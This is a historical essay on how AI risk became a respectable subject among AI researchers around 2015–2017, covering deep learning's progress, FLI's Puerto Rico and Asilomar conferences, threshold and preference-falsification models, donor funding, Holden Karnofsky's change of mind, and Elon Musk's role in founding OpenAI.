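Others reinterpreted the progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted that it would take at least 20 more years of basic research before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a network that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system only made automatic associations and did not understand what it saw, but added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong. His objection may well have been right,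 but a researcher who reasoned this way could be wrong by two decades about what machines would do without changing his view of how far away real intelligence was.

DeepMind's founders are the main exception. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman knew deep learning well, and *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) lists all three among the open letter's ten authors. Unlike most of their colleagues, they were openly trying to build general intelligence. People who worked on the same kind of network could disagree about the danger, and this may have depended more on what they thought the networks would lead to than on how well they understood the networks.

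### Would the warnings have worked without it?

Bill Joy in 2000 and the AAAI panel in 2009 could not point to a similar run of results, and interest faded both times. Bart Selman told Khatchadourian that the panel's attitude was "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." Deep learning then transformed the field, and six years after their sceptical report, Selman and Horvitz helped write the open letter asking for research on AI safety.

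This doesn't prove that deep learning changed their minds. In January 2015 Selman still thought superintelligence was not much of a worry, so his opinion of the danger had changed less than his willingness to support research. By 2015 there were also institutes, donors and a bestselling book, and the letter asked for much less than the earlier warnings had seemed to. Three episodes are too few to separate the effects of all these things.

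The kind of progress seems to have mattered. IBM's chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, three years before Joy's essay, but that didn't make AI researchers worry about losing control. As Khatchadourian points out, it couldn't have beaten a three-year-old at noughts and crosses. People could admire it and still believe that each new ability would need its own long research programme. Deep learning made that harder to believe, because similar methods improved vision, speech and game-playing within a few years.

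Progress in deep learning was probably necessary for a broad change of opinion among AI researchers, though not for individuals such as McAllester and Davison, who were already worried. It clearly wasn't sufficient, since many people who saw all the results remained unconvinced.

Advances in deep learning may also have helped in a way unrelated to the argument for risk, by making researchers less worried about funding. Researchers had learned from the AI winters to fear anything that might frighten off their funders. By 2016, a prominent researcher whom Karnofsky quotes thought that industry had probably invested more in AI over five years than governments had since the field began. People with several companies competing to hire them could more safely discuss the downsides of their work. There is no direct evidence that they reasoned this way, and LeCun, who had one of the best jobs in the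 field, still worried about hype.

Deep learning therefore looks more like a background condition than a trigger. It made the change possible over several years, but the results themselves don't explain why so many researchers spoke up in January 2015 rather than in 2013 or 2016. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given both kinds of explanation. Its *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* credits recent breakthroughs with making many experts take superintelligence seriously. *The AI Wars* (Conn 2015), which FLI published that December, says that few AI researchers were worried at the start of the year and attributes the change to Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and two open letters. FLI had organised the conference, so the second account reflects well on it, but that account does fit the dates better.

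The sale of DeepMind is the closest thing to a technical trigger, because it happened at a definite time, only three months before Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published their warning. Yet the landmarks they cited were self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri. When Open Philanthropy's advisers picked the advances that had most impressed AI researchers, they deliberately left out self-driving cars and the *Jeopardy!* win. The public and the researchers had both noticed that AI was improving, but different advances had impressed them.

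## How did FLI's private conferences change what researchers would say?

From January 2 to 5, 2015, FLI brought about 80 people to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and nearly all of them had signed FLI's open letter by the time they left. Two years later, FLI held a larger meeting of the same kind at Asilomar in California. The arguments and much of the technical progress predated the first meeting, so if the conferences made a difference, it was probably by changing what researchers thought they could say in front of one another.

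### The Puerto Rico meeting

Max Tegmark, who hosted the conference, thought the debate about AI was "completely dysfunctional". In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, he recalled that people outside the field were raising concerns, while people inside it either weren't thinking about them or felt threatened, partly because they feared for their funding. The two groups seldom spoke, and each thought the other was crazy, reckless or unscrupulous. Tegmark wanted to get them in the same place, so he sent an invitation with a picture of a man digging his car out of three feet of snow beside one of the beach by the hotel, and asked people where they would rather be in early January.

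The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, including Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, DeepMind's three founders, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Jaan Tallinn, CSER and FLI itself provided the money and organisational support. The funders were worried about AI risk, but some of the most senior people in AI hosted the event, so it was hard to dismiss as a gathering of cranks.

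FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talks or remarks without permission. This is stricter than the usual Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. The promise mattered because Musk's remark about the demon and Hawking's BBC interview were only weeks old, and a researcher who speculated aloud about superintelligence could reasonably fear ending up in the same headline. But FLI later published the programme, many of the speakers' slides and a group photograph with 79 names under it, so anyone could find out who had attended.

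The programme had five three-hour sessions, and only one was about superintelligence. The others covered law and ethics, the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, and an overview. The superintelligence session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was on the second afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Yudkowsky joined the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. FLI had asked that morning's speakers to leave questions about machines' goals until then. FLI also set aside more than two hours after lunch on both full days for "free play" and small discussions on the beach.

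By the time they reached the difficult subject, the guests had spent almost two days eating and talking together. Tegmark told The New Yorker later that year that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights, but that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session started. The guests also answered a survey about how long it would be before an AI could reason indistinguishably from a person. A participant's notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) mentions signing the letter "circulated at the conference", and Conn (2015) says in FLI's review of its year, *2015*, that "essentially everyone had signed" by the end. Musk closed the meeting by promising $10 million for research.

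### The Asilomar meeting

The second conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the site where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 attendees, about twice as many as appear in the Puerto Rico photograph. They included three of the best-known sceptics, none of whom is in that photograph. Yann LeCun gave a talk about human-level AI, Oren Etzioni sat on the panel that followed, and Andrew Ng discussed automation and work.

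| | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| People FLI names as attending | 79 in the photograph | More than 150 |
| Main sessions on superintelligence | One of five | One of five |
| Privacy | No press; nothing shared without permission | Talks and slides published if the speaker agreed |
| Some of the sceptics present | Margaret Boden, Robin Hanson | LeCun, Ng, Etzioni, Boden |
| Document | The open letter | The 23 Asilomar AI Principles |

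The main programme was so similar to 2015's that even the title of the superintelligence session barely changed. The important difference was a two-day workshop just beforehand, where researchers with FLI grants presented technical work on subjects such as how a system might learn human values and how to verify what it will do. At one panel they argued over whether a self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. The organisers could now show actual research, whereas in 2015 they had mostly been able to offer reasons for doing it.

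FLI also used the meeting to write the principles. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the purpose of the conference was to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". Beforehand, the staff had gone through existing reports on AI and turned the views they found into draft principles. The caveat "should it exist" is sensible, but organisers who give people a draft to amend are more likely to leave with a shared vision than to find that there isn't one.

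Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex was a guest at Asilomar and thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes". Guests discussed them over lunch at separate tables. He heard that some people rolled their eyes, others became very emotional, and people at some tables nearly came to blows.

Alexander joked that the broad agenda gave researchers cover. An AI researcher could tell friends that he was going to hear about autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and unemployed Go players, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because he happened to be in the area. People do risk their reputations more readily when they have an innocent explanation. But if anyone could have gone for the economics or the beach, a famous researcher's attendance is weak evidence of what he thinks about superintelligence, while his signature on a letter is much harder to explain away.

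### Why everyone might stay silent

Suppose many researchers privately think AI risk is worth studying, but each believes the others would think less of anyone who said so. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that keeping quiet is wise. This can last for years, even if almost none of them would actually think less of someone who spoke up.

The economist Timur Kuran argues that revolutions take people by surprise because of preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one thinks because of social pressure. People who hate a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) points out that hardly anyone foresaw the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates the spring before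 that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never* applies the same explanation to eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

Kuran assumed that people care about both their reputation and their integrity. Let x stand for how far someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S for the share of people whom they expect to support it openly. They join the opposition if

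F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the reputational rewards for siding with the opposition and with the government, and each grows as that side gains supporters. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer someone's public position is to their private one. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so each person has a level of support at which they change sides.

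For AI risk, the "opposition" is the people who say openly that the danger deserves study. As a made-up example, suppose the reputational reward for joining either side is twice that side's share of the field, and the satisfaction of honesty is x for speaking up and 1 − x for staying silent, where x is how convinced the researcher privately is. A researcher who is quite convinced, with x at 0.9, speaks up once more than 30% of the field seems willing to. An undecided researcher, with x at 0.5, waits for more than half. If nobody seems willing, both stay silent, and an observer can't tell them apart from researchers who think the subject is nonsense.

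What happens next depends on how people's thresholds are distributed. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) defines a threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must act before a given person does. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to join in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single rioter.

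A hypothetical group of ten researchers illustrates how this might work for AI risk. The first will speak openly once one other person has, the second once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for ten. All ten are willing to speak, but none has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts. The middle column of the table shows what happens after a prestigious outsider says the danger deserves study. The last column shows what happens after the same statement if the second researcher's threshold is 3 instead of 2.

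| People who have spoken so far | Original group | Second threshold raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody starts | Nobody starts |
| 1 (the outsider) | Researcher 1 speaks | Researcher 1 speaks |
| 2 | Researcher 2 speaks | Nobody speaks, and the process stops |
| 3 to 10 | Researchers 3 to 10 speak, one after another | – |

The two groups are identical except for a small difference in one person's caution, yet a journalist would probably report that the first was deeply worried about AI and that the second contained one eccentric. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

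That warning applies to Bill Joy's essay in 2000. It led to no lasting change among AI researchers, but that doesn't prove they all disagreed with him. The few who might have spoken next could have been waiting for one more person to speak first. The model may also explain why a conference could succeed where one famous voice didn't. If two outsiders speak to the cautious group instead of one, researcher 1 becomes the third speaker, which is enough for researchers 2 and 3 to speak, and eventually all ten do. A meeting where dozens of people discuss the subject seriously could get past many such gaps at once.

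Unlike private conversations, a conference can also create common knowledge across a group, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If one researcher privately tells another that he is worried, neither learns what everyone else thinks. When a whole room applauds a speaker, each person sees that the others approve and that the others have seen it too. A signed public letter can spread the same knowledge to people who weren't in the room.

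The worked example treats all speakers as equal, but some people matter more. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that powerful people's views put more pressure on others because powerful people can do more to reward or punish. This is one reason to think that a signature from Horvitz or Russell had more influence within AI than a warning from Hawking. The model also takes people's thresholds as given. Deep learning, Bostrom's book and Russell's talks could all have lowered them before the Puerto Rico conference, and a conference with the same design in 2005 might have produced no signatures.

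### How agreement can outrun belief

The same process can also draw in people who don't privately agree. In Kuran's formula, with the made-up rewards used above, a researcher with x at only 0.2 still joins once more than 65% of the field seems to have joined. He joins because staying out has become more uncomfortable than pretending, though he hasn't changed his mind.

Suppose that only four of the ten researchers think the danger is serious. Three others have no opinion but join them because they assume so many clever colleagues must know something. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. The last three privately disagree but join to avoid looking careless, which is a reputational cascade. All ten end up saying that AI risk deserves attention, just as they did when all ten believed it, so counting signatures can't show how many of them believe it.

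Kuran and Sunstein were writing about public scares over pollution and food, but some of their observations fit a research field well. They point out that when nearly everyone seems to agree, only people who object have to explain themselves at length, so sceptics may join in "simply to be left alone". They also imagine a graduate student who hides her real opinion from two audiences, playing down a toxic spill in front of her sceptical advisers and then exaggerating it for reporters. An AI researcher in 2015 could likewise find it prudent to sound calm in the department and concerned in front of a worried donor.

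Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to set off such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", after the mental habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The term fits Tegmark fairly well, since he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he held the first Puerto Rico conference because he wanted AI safety to become more mainstream. Kuran and Sunstein didn't mean the term purely as an insult. They thought such campaigns often get people to discuss a problem they have neglected for too long, but warned that a campaign can work whether or not the problem is real.

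The pressure a consensus exerts depends on both its width (how many people seem to hold the view) and its depth (how strongly they seem to hold it). A view that many people hold mildly is easy to resist in public, and it reveals less about what they privately think. The open letter had thousands of signatures but asked for very little, so the consensus behind it was probably wide but shallow.

### What the participants reported

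The best evidence of hidden interest comes from Alexander, who wrote in his notes on Asilomar that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker described a postdoc who had pursued his interest in the subject secretly so that his professor wouldn't find out. The postdoc later learned that the professor was also researching it and keeping it secret from everyone else. This is an almost pure case of preference falsification, because each was hiding his interest from someone who shared it.

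It is also a single story about two unnamed people, and it reached Alexander's readers third-hand. He didn't say when it happened. If the secrecy lasted beyond January 2015, the Puerto Rico meeting hadn't ended the taboo for everyone. A speaker at Asilomar still wanted to break the taboo, which also suggests that it had survived. But the story fits what Russell and Andrew Davison had said about researchers' reluctance to speak openly.

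Alexander also suggested that guests may have appeared to agree more than they did. He thought the conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone considered research on AI's goals valuable, but in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Guests heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo, heard the applause, and then heard about the grants. Anyone who privately disagreed had good reason to think they were alone. Alexander supported the cause and was pleased with the result, which makes his remark more credible than it would be from an opponent.

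In the podcast, Tegmark remembers that people who had thought each other crazy sat together over lunch and some wine at the Puerto Rico meeting, and decided that the other person was "much more reasonable" than they had expected. Bostrom says the meeting was designed to get the two communities to listen to each other and not form two camps that "throw grenades over a wall". He had feared that AI researchers would close ranks and deny any risk, leaving safety researchers outside with ideas that nobody building AI would use. Neither says much about researchers discovering that their colleagues secretly agreed with them.

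In these recollections, the guests had misjudged the people worried about AI more than they had misjudged their own colleagues. Researchers who thought the worriers were cranks had to meet them to learn otherwise, whereas if researchers had been hiding their own concern, learning one another's views should have been enough to change what they said, even without the worried outsiders there. Tegmark gives a further reason, that people's idea of the subject changed. He says much of the taboo "melted away" once they realised that AI safety could mean concrete technical work and didn't have to mean shouting for AI to stop.

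There is some evidence for each account. The MIRI researcher had expected guests in Puerto Rico to dispute that superintelligence posed a serious risk, and was surprised when they didn't. If they already accepted the risk when they arrived, the meeting revealed their views more than it changed them. But Tegmark told the Valium story in the same year as the conference, so he didn't invent the hostility between the two groups in hindsight. The conference could easily have changed some guests' views and revealed what others already thought.

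Later recollections are less reliable about details. Tegmark told 80,000 Hours that the conference grew out of a New Year's resolution, made on 1 January 2015, to stop complaining about things unless he was doing something about them. Guests began arriving in Puerto Rico the next day, and he had already co-founded FLI in 2014, so he must have had the year wrong. The Last Invention also attributes a promise to avoid an AI race to the Puerto Rico conference, but the text it quotes is from the Asilomar principles, which came two years later. These errors don't cast doubt on the main story, but people who tell it often may have made it neater.

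### Who told the story, and who was invited?

Most of the people who call the Puerto Rico conference a turning point helped to organise it, helped to pay for it or benefited from it. Conn was working for FLI when she wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting. She gave no figures, and the surveys by Michie and by Müller and Bostrom had found a good deal of concern much earlier. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) calls the first meeting a "landmark", but the centre had supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* says that people broadly recognise the institute's own principles as "formative". These organisations may be right, but they would probably have written much the same if the conferences had had only a small effect.

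The guest list makes it even harder to judge what the first conference did. About one in five of the people named under the Puerto Rico photograph worked for FLI, MIRI, FHI or CSER, or had helped to found one of them. The AI researchers had accepted an invitation to an event with an afternoon on the intelligence explosion, and someone who found that idea ridiculous might well have declined. The pictures of the beach may have reduced this bias by attracting people who didn't much care about the topic. Still, when nearly everyone in a chosen group signs a letter, that doesn't show what the field thinks, or even that the conference changed the signatories' minds.

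Some of the field's leaders were also willing to be associated with the subject before the meeting began, since Horvitz, Norvig, Selman and the rest of the organising committee had already agreed to put their names to the conference. The conference can't have caused their willingness, though it could have made it visible to everyone else.

The letter's spread beyond the conference is better evidence. LeCun and Etzioni both signed it, although neither is in the Puerto Rico photograph. The subject also soon reached the field's public conferences. Later that month, Tegmark, Russell and two other participants went to AAAI's annual conference to encourage researchers to consider safety, and Russell spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI. In July FLI had a booth at the machine-learning conference ICML, and in December its staff helped to organise a symposium at NIPS, with a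 panel on long-term research priorities. All of this comes from FLI's own account, and FLI's people did much of the talking. It shows that they could get a platform at the field's main conferences, but not that their audiences agreed with them.

The 2009 AAAI panel is a rough comparison. It was also a small, invited meeting, led by Horvitz and Selman, yet it ended in scepticism, so a private setting and eminent hosts evidently weren't enough. In Puerto Rico, the people worried about AI risk were present themselves, and the organisers asked everyone for a signature instead of leaving the chairs to summarise the discussion. But deep learning had also transformed the field by then, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the meeting's design.

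Anonymous surveys are a better test, because people have little reason to misrepresent their views when nobody can identify them. If the conferences had persuaded many researchers, private concern should have risen between 2013 and 2016. The two surveys from those years show no clear rise, though they are hard to compare. Public talk about the risk changed far more. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if many researchers were already mildly concerned and became more willing to admit it.

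The 2016 survey also suggests that the applause at Asilomar a few months later made the field look more enthusiastic about working on AI risk than it was. Most of the machine-learning researchers surveyed thought other problems were more valuable to work on at the time.

Signatures could overstate agreement even when people were sincere, because a list of signatories doesn't record their doubts. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin, a philosopher of technology who attended Asilomar, told FLI he had signed the principles because he thought they consolidated earlier proposals and seemed to be heading in the right direction. But he worried about the principle that efforts against catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". He had serious doubts about this method because, if someone multiplies an enormous harm by a minute probability, the size of the harm can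 overwhelm the calculation every time.

Lin also said that "there is no AI community", only a patchwork of programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others with no common training or professional code. If he was right, no single conference could have set off a cascade through the whole field, because people watch the colleagues whose opinion matters to them. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which change what one group says without changing what others say. This fits David Krueger's memory that the deep-learning researchers around him dismissed even Russell. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whose example would have influenced other deep-learning researchers most, are all missing from the Puerto Rico photograph. Deep learning did have some representation, since the photograph includes Ilya Sutskever, who had built the 2012 ImageNet winner with Hinton.

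Prominent sceptics don't seem to have felt much pressure to conform. Selman was still playing down superintelligence in the month of the Puerto Rico conference, which he had helped to organise, and LeCun was no less sceptical after speaking at Asilomar. The conferences apparently made it easier to express concern without suppressing doubt. But LeCun and Selman had secure positions. A postdoc looking for a job or one of the new grants had more reason to go along with the other guests, and there seems to be no record of what the junior guests privately thought.

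## Did donors' money cause the shift or follow it?

A researcher who wanted to work on AI risk in 2014 had few places to ask for money. GiveWell put the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) 2013 budget at about $1 million, and MIRI raised about $1.2 million in 2014. MIRI had raised slightly more the year before, but only because of a single gift of about $525,000. By 2017 there was far more money. If it came before AI risk gained respectability, researchers may have become interested in the danger because they were paid to. If it came afterwards, donors were probably reacting to the same book, conference and technical results as everyone else.

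### The sums in order

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million promised |
| July 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 research teams, through FLI | About $7 million, mostly from Musk's gift |
| December 2015 | Musk and others | OpenAI | $1 billion pledged |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5.5 million |
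| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FLI | $100,000 |

Most of the $10 million that Musk promised in Puerto Rico was for technical research on AI, according to CSER (2015), and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI then invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million. It received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million.

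Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser. They concluded that FLI would have to turn away good projects, so they added $1,186,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). On 1 July FLI announced the 37 winners. Three projects were about how AI systems might learn what people want by watching them, and a MIRI project was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Others were about AI's effects on the economy or getting AI systems to explain their decisions.

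The grants varied a lot in size. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's small research project, got $49,310, enough for one part-time researcher for a year. A study of how to keep people in control of autonomous weapons got $136,000, and a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre was to get $1.5 million, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that this last grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human machines. The field must have been small if a grant of about £1 million, shared with Cambridge, was enough to do that.

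Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million grant to the Berkeley centre was its largest in the field up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust also funded the centre. The trust, a British charity that supports research across academic disciplines, had already backed the Cambridge centre that carries its name. Unlike the other funders, it had no obvious ties to effective altruism or Silicon Valley.

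OpenAI's non-profit received only roughly an eighth of the $1 billion pledged to it, and that took years to arrive. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, had planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015, Elon Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. OpenAI published those figures to answer a lawsuit from Musk, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives a similar figure for his contribution, $38 million.

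The pledge may still have had much of its effect on the day OpenAI announced it. In the emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. A researcher deciding whether to leave Google could see that OpenAI expected to be rich, but had no way to know that most of the money would never come.

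### What a grant changes

Grants can make AI risk a respectable subject even if nobody becomes more worried about extinction. A grant lets a professor hire a student to work on what was previously a private interest. The student publishes papers, and other academics have to review them. After a few years, some people's careers depend on the subject being respectable.

The Future of Life Institute also made it easy for researchers to apply for grants without admitting a past mistake, even if they thought Bostrom was wrong. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) said that AI research had for many years been "appropriately focused" on making AI effective, and that success now made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well.

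For example, Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, told Oregon State University that the real risks might be less dramatic than some people imagined. He was more concerned that AI, like other complex engineered systems, wouldn't always work. But he called the new attention, and the funding behind it, "a very important step". That July he won a grant to study how a learning system could detect situations its designers hadn't anticipated.

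Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI, won a grant too, as did Francesca Rossi, the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes all three on the value of the programme or of their projects. New grant winners usually think well of the programme that funded them, so their praise is weak evidence. Their names on the list of winners probably mattered more, since a sceptical colleague could hardly dismiss the subject as a hobby for outsiders when the heads of the field's main societies had money to work on it.

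The 300 applications are harder to interpret. They show that many academics were willing to be associated with the subject within months of the open letter, which would be surprising if it still carried the stigma it had in 2009. But a new fund with broad criteria also attracts academics who can describe their existing work in its terms. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found funding elsewhere, which suggests that at least a few were ordinary research with a new justification.

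The grants were also poorly suited to attracting the people whose opinion was becoming most important. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it limited overheads, the share that a university keeps for its own costs, to 15%. Musk had required FLI to spend his money evenly over three years, which made shorter projects awkward to fund. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were one reason, and that the withdrawals helped explain why the winners included rather little deep learning. A grant of $100,000 was unlikely to win over deep-learning researchers while companies were competing to hire them.

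### Holden Karnofsky changes his mind

Open Philanthropy is the best test of whether the money or the shift came first, because Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, recorded what he believed at each stage. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his full account.

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007. He found it fascinating and accepted that a very powerful AI system wouldn't necessarily have goals that suited people. But MIRI had no impressive endorsements from people who seemed to have relevant expertise, and he thought this was the most important fact about the organization. He assumed that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state.

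By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the main objection. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent", which chooses actions and carries them out. He thought it could be a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves people to decide what to do with it. That year he published a long criticism of MIRI, based partly on this distinction and partly on MIRI's lack of endorsements.

The experts' silence was good evidence against MIRI only if they had looked at its arguments and would have spoken up if convinced. Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the subject, or didn't want to discuss it for fear of "appearing unserious", and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Their accounts also give some independent support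 to the idea that researchers kept quiet to protect their reputations, though Karnofsky heard this second-hand and from friends.

Karnofsky started a formal investigation in January 2014. When *Superintelligence* came out that summer, its reception astonished him. He had skimmed the book beforehand and thought it was a clearer and more careful version of what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that aligning an AI system's goals with human values was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he didn't see any AI researcher use his argument about tools. His friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which would mean those colleagues hadn't already considered and rejected them.

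When Open Philanthropy learned of the Puerto Rico conference, it paused its investigation and sent representatives. Their reports convinced Karnofsky that the strong objections he had imagined didn't exist. By early 2015 he believed the risk was real. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority that March and gave FLI its $1,186,000 in the summer. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), the short version he published in September 2016, again lists the book's reception and the reports from the conference among his reasons, along with getting to know the field.

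In this case the respectability came before the money, but it wasn't the only thing that influenced Karnofsky. In June 2014, before Bostrom's book was on sale, he had already written that he guessed AI risk was being neglected without good reason and that, if so, he hoped to make it a priority. His own conversations had therefore partly persuaded him before Bostrom or FLI could. Progress in deep learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it would be hard to see how such systems reached their decisions. Another reason for his shift was that MIRI had become better run.

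He also didn't take the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was so broad. GiveWell's staff argued in an August 2015 report that the signatures were a reason for concern whether or not the signatories meant to support research on loss of control. If they did, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they didn't, they had apparently signed without thinking hard about it, so the people best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so. The second argument has some merit, since experts who haven't thought hard about a danger can't reassure anyone about it. But this reasoning meant that almost nothing about the signatures could have made the staff less worried.

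Respectability also nearly deterred Karnofsky from funding work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy looked for problems that other donors had neglected, and he worried that whatever had convinced him might have convinced everyone else at the same time. He wondered whether the letter and Musk's gift meant that AI risk was no longer neglected.

Open Philanthropy is hard to treat as an outside judge of AI risk, because it disclosed a long list of ties between its staff and the people involved in FLI's competition. MIRI's former director worked as an analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded and from which Open Philanthropy grew. MIRI's current director shared a house with two more of its analysts, and one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky also admitted that growing warmer towards effective altruists made him trust their arguments more. But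 friendship can't explain why he changed his mind when he did, because he had known people in this circle since 2007 and had spent years telling them they were wrong.

### What did Musk want?

FLI said that researchers' agreement had persuaded Musk to give his $10 million, and he said much the same at the time: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". If so, the signatures came before the money, and most of the guests in Puerto Rico probably didn't sign in the hope of a grant. People who signed later, after newspapers had reported the gift, may have known that money was available.

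Musk was already worried about AI by then, though, and was an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The researchers' agreement more likely persuaded him that there was a respectable way to fund work on the risk.

The evidence about OpenAI is better, because Musk sued the company and the court published his private correspondence. In May 2015 Altman wrote to him that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed a laboratory to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

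That November, Musk explained why he would give the project time he could have spent on his other companies, according to Field in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest existential threat in the near term, he wrote, "action should follow belief". He was writing privately to a business partner who already shared the worry, so he had little reason to fake it, and it is hard to argue that he was only using the danger for publicity.

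Musk was also obsessed with DeepMind. He wanted to call the new laboratory "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and in February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He quarrelled with Larry Page of Google about extinction. According to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived.

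By 2017 the quarrel was about who would control OpenAI. In August, Musk's money manager held back Musk's usual quarterly gift of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep doing so. In September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that he had said he didn't want to control the final AI, but had shown them in the negotiations that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They said that OpenAI existed partly to prevent Hassabis from becoming a dictator, and that it would be a bad idea to make it possible for Musk to become one. Musk answered that he wouldn't fund them until they made a firm commitment to stay.

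Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) took such exchanges as a sign that the industry's leaders cared more about money, power and rivalry than about saving humanity. The verdict didn't settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). A desire for power and a desire to save humanity can easily coexist. Believing that the first superintelligence will decide the future gives someone a strong reason to want to be in charge of it, and the belief appeals to people who already like being in charge.

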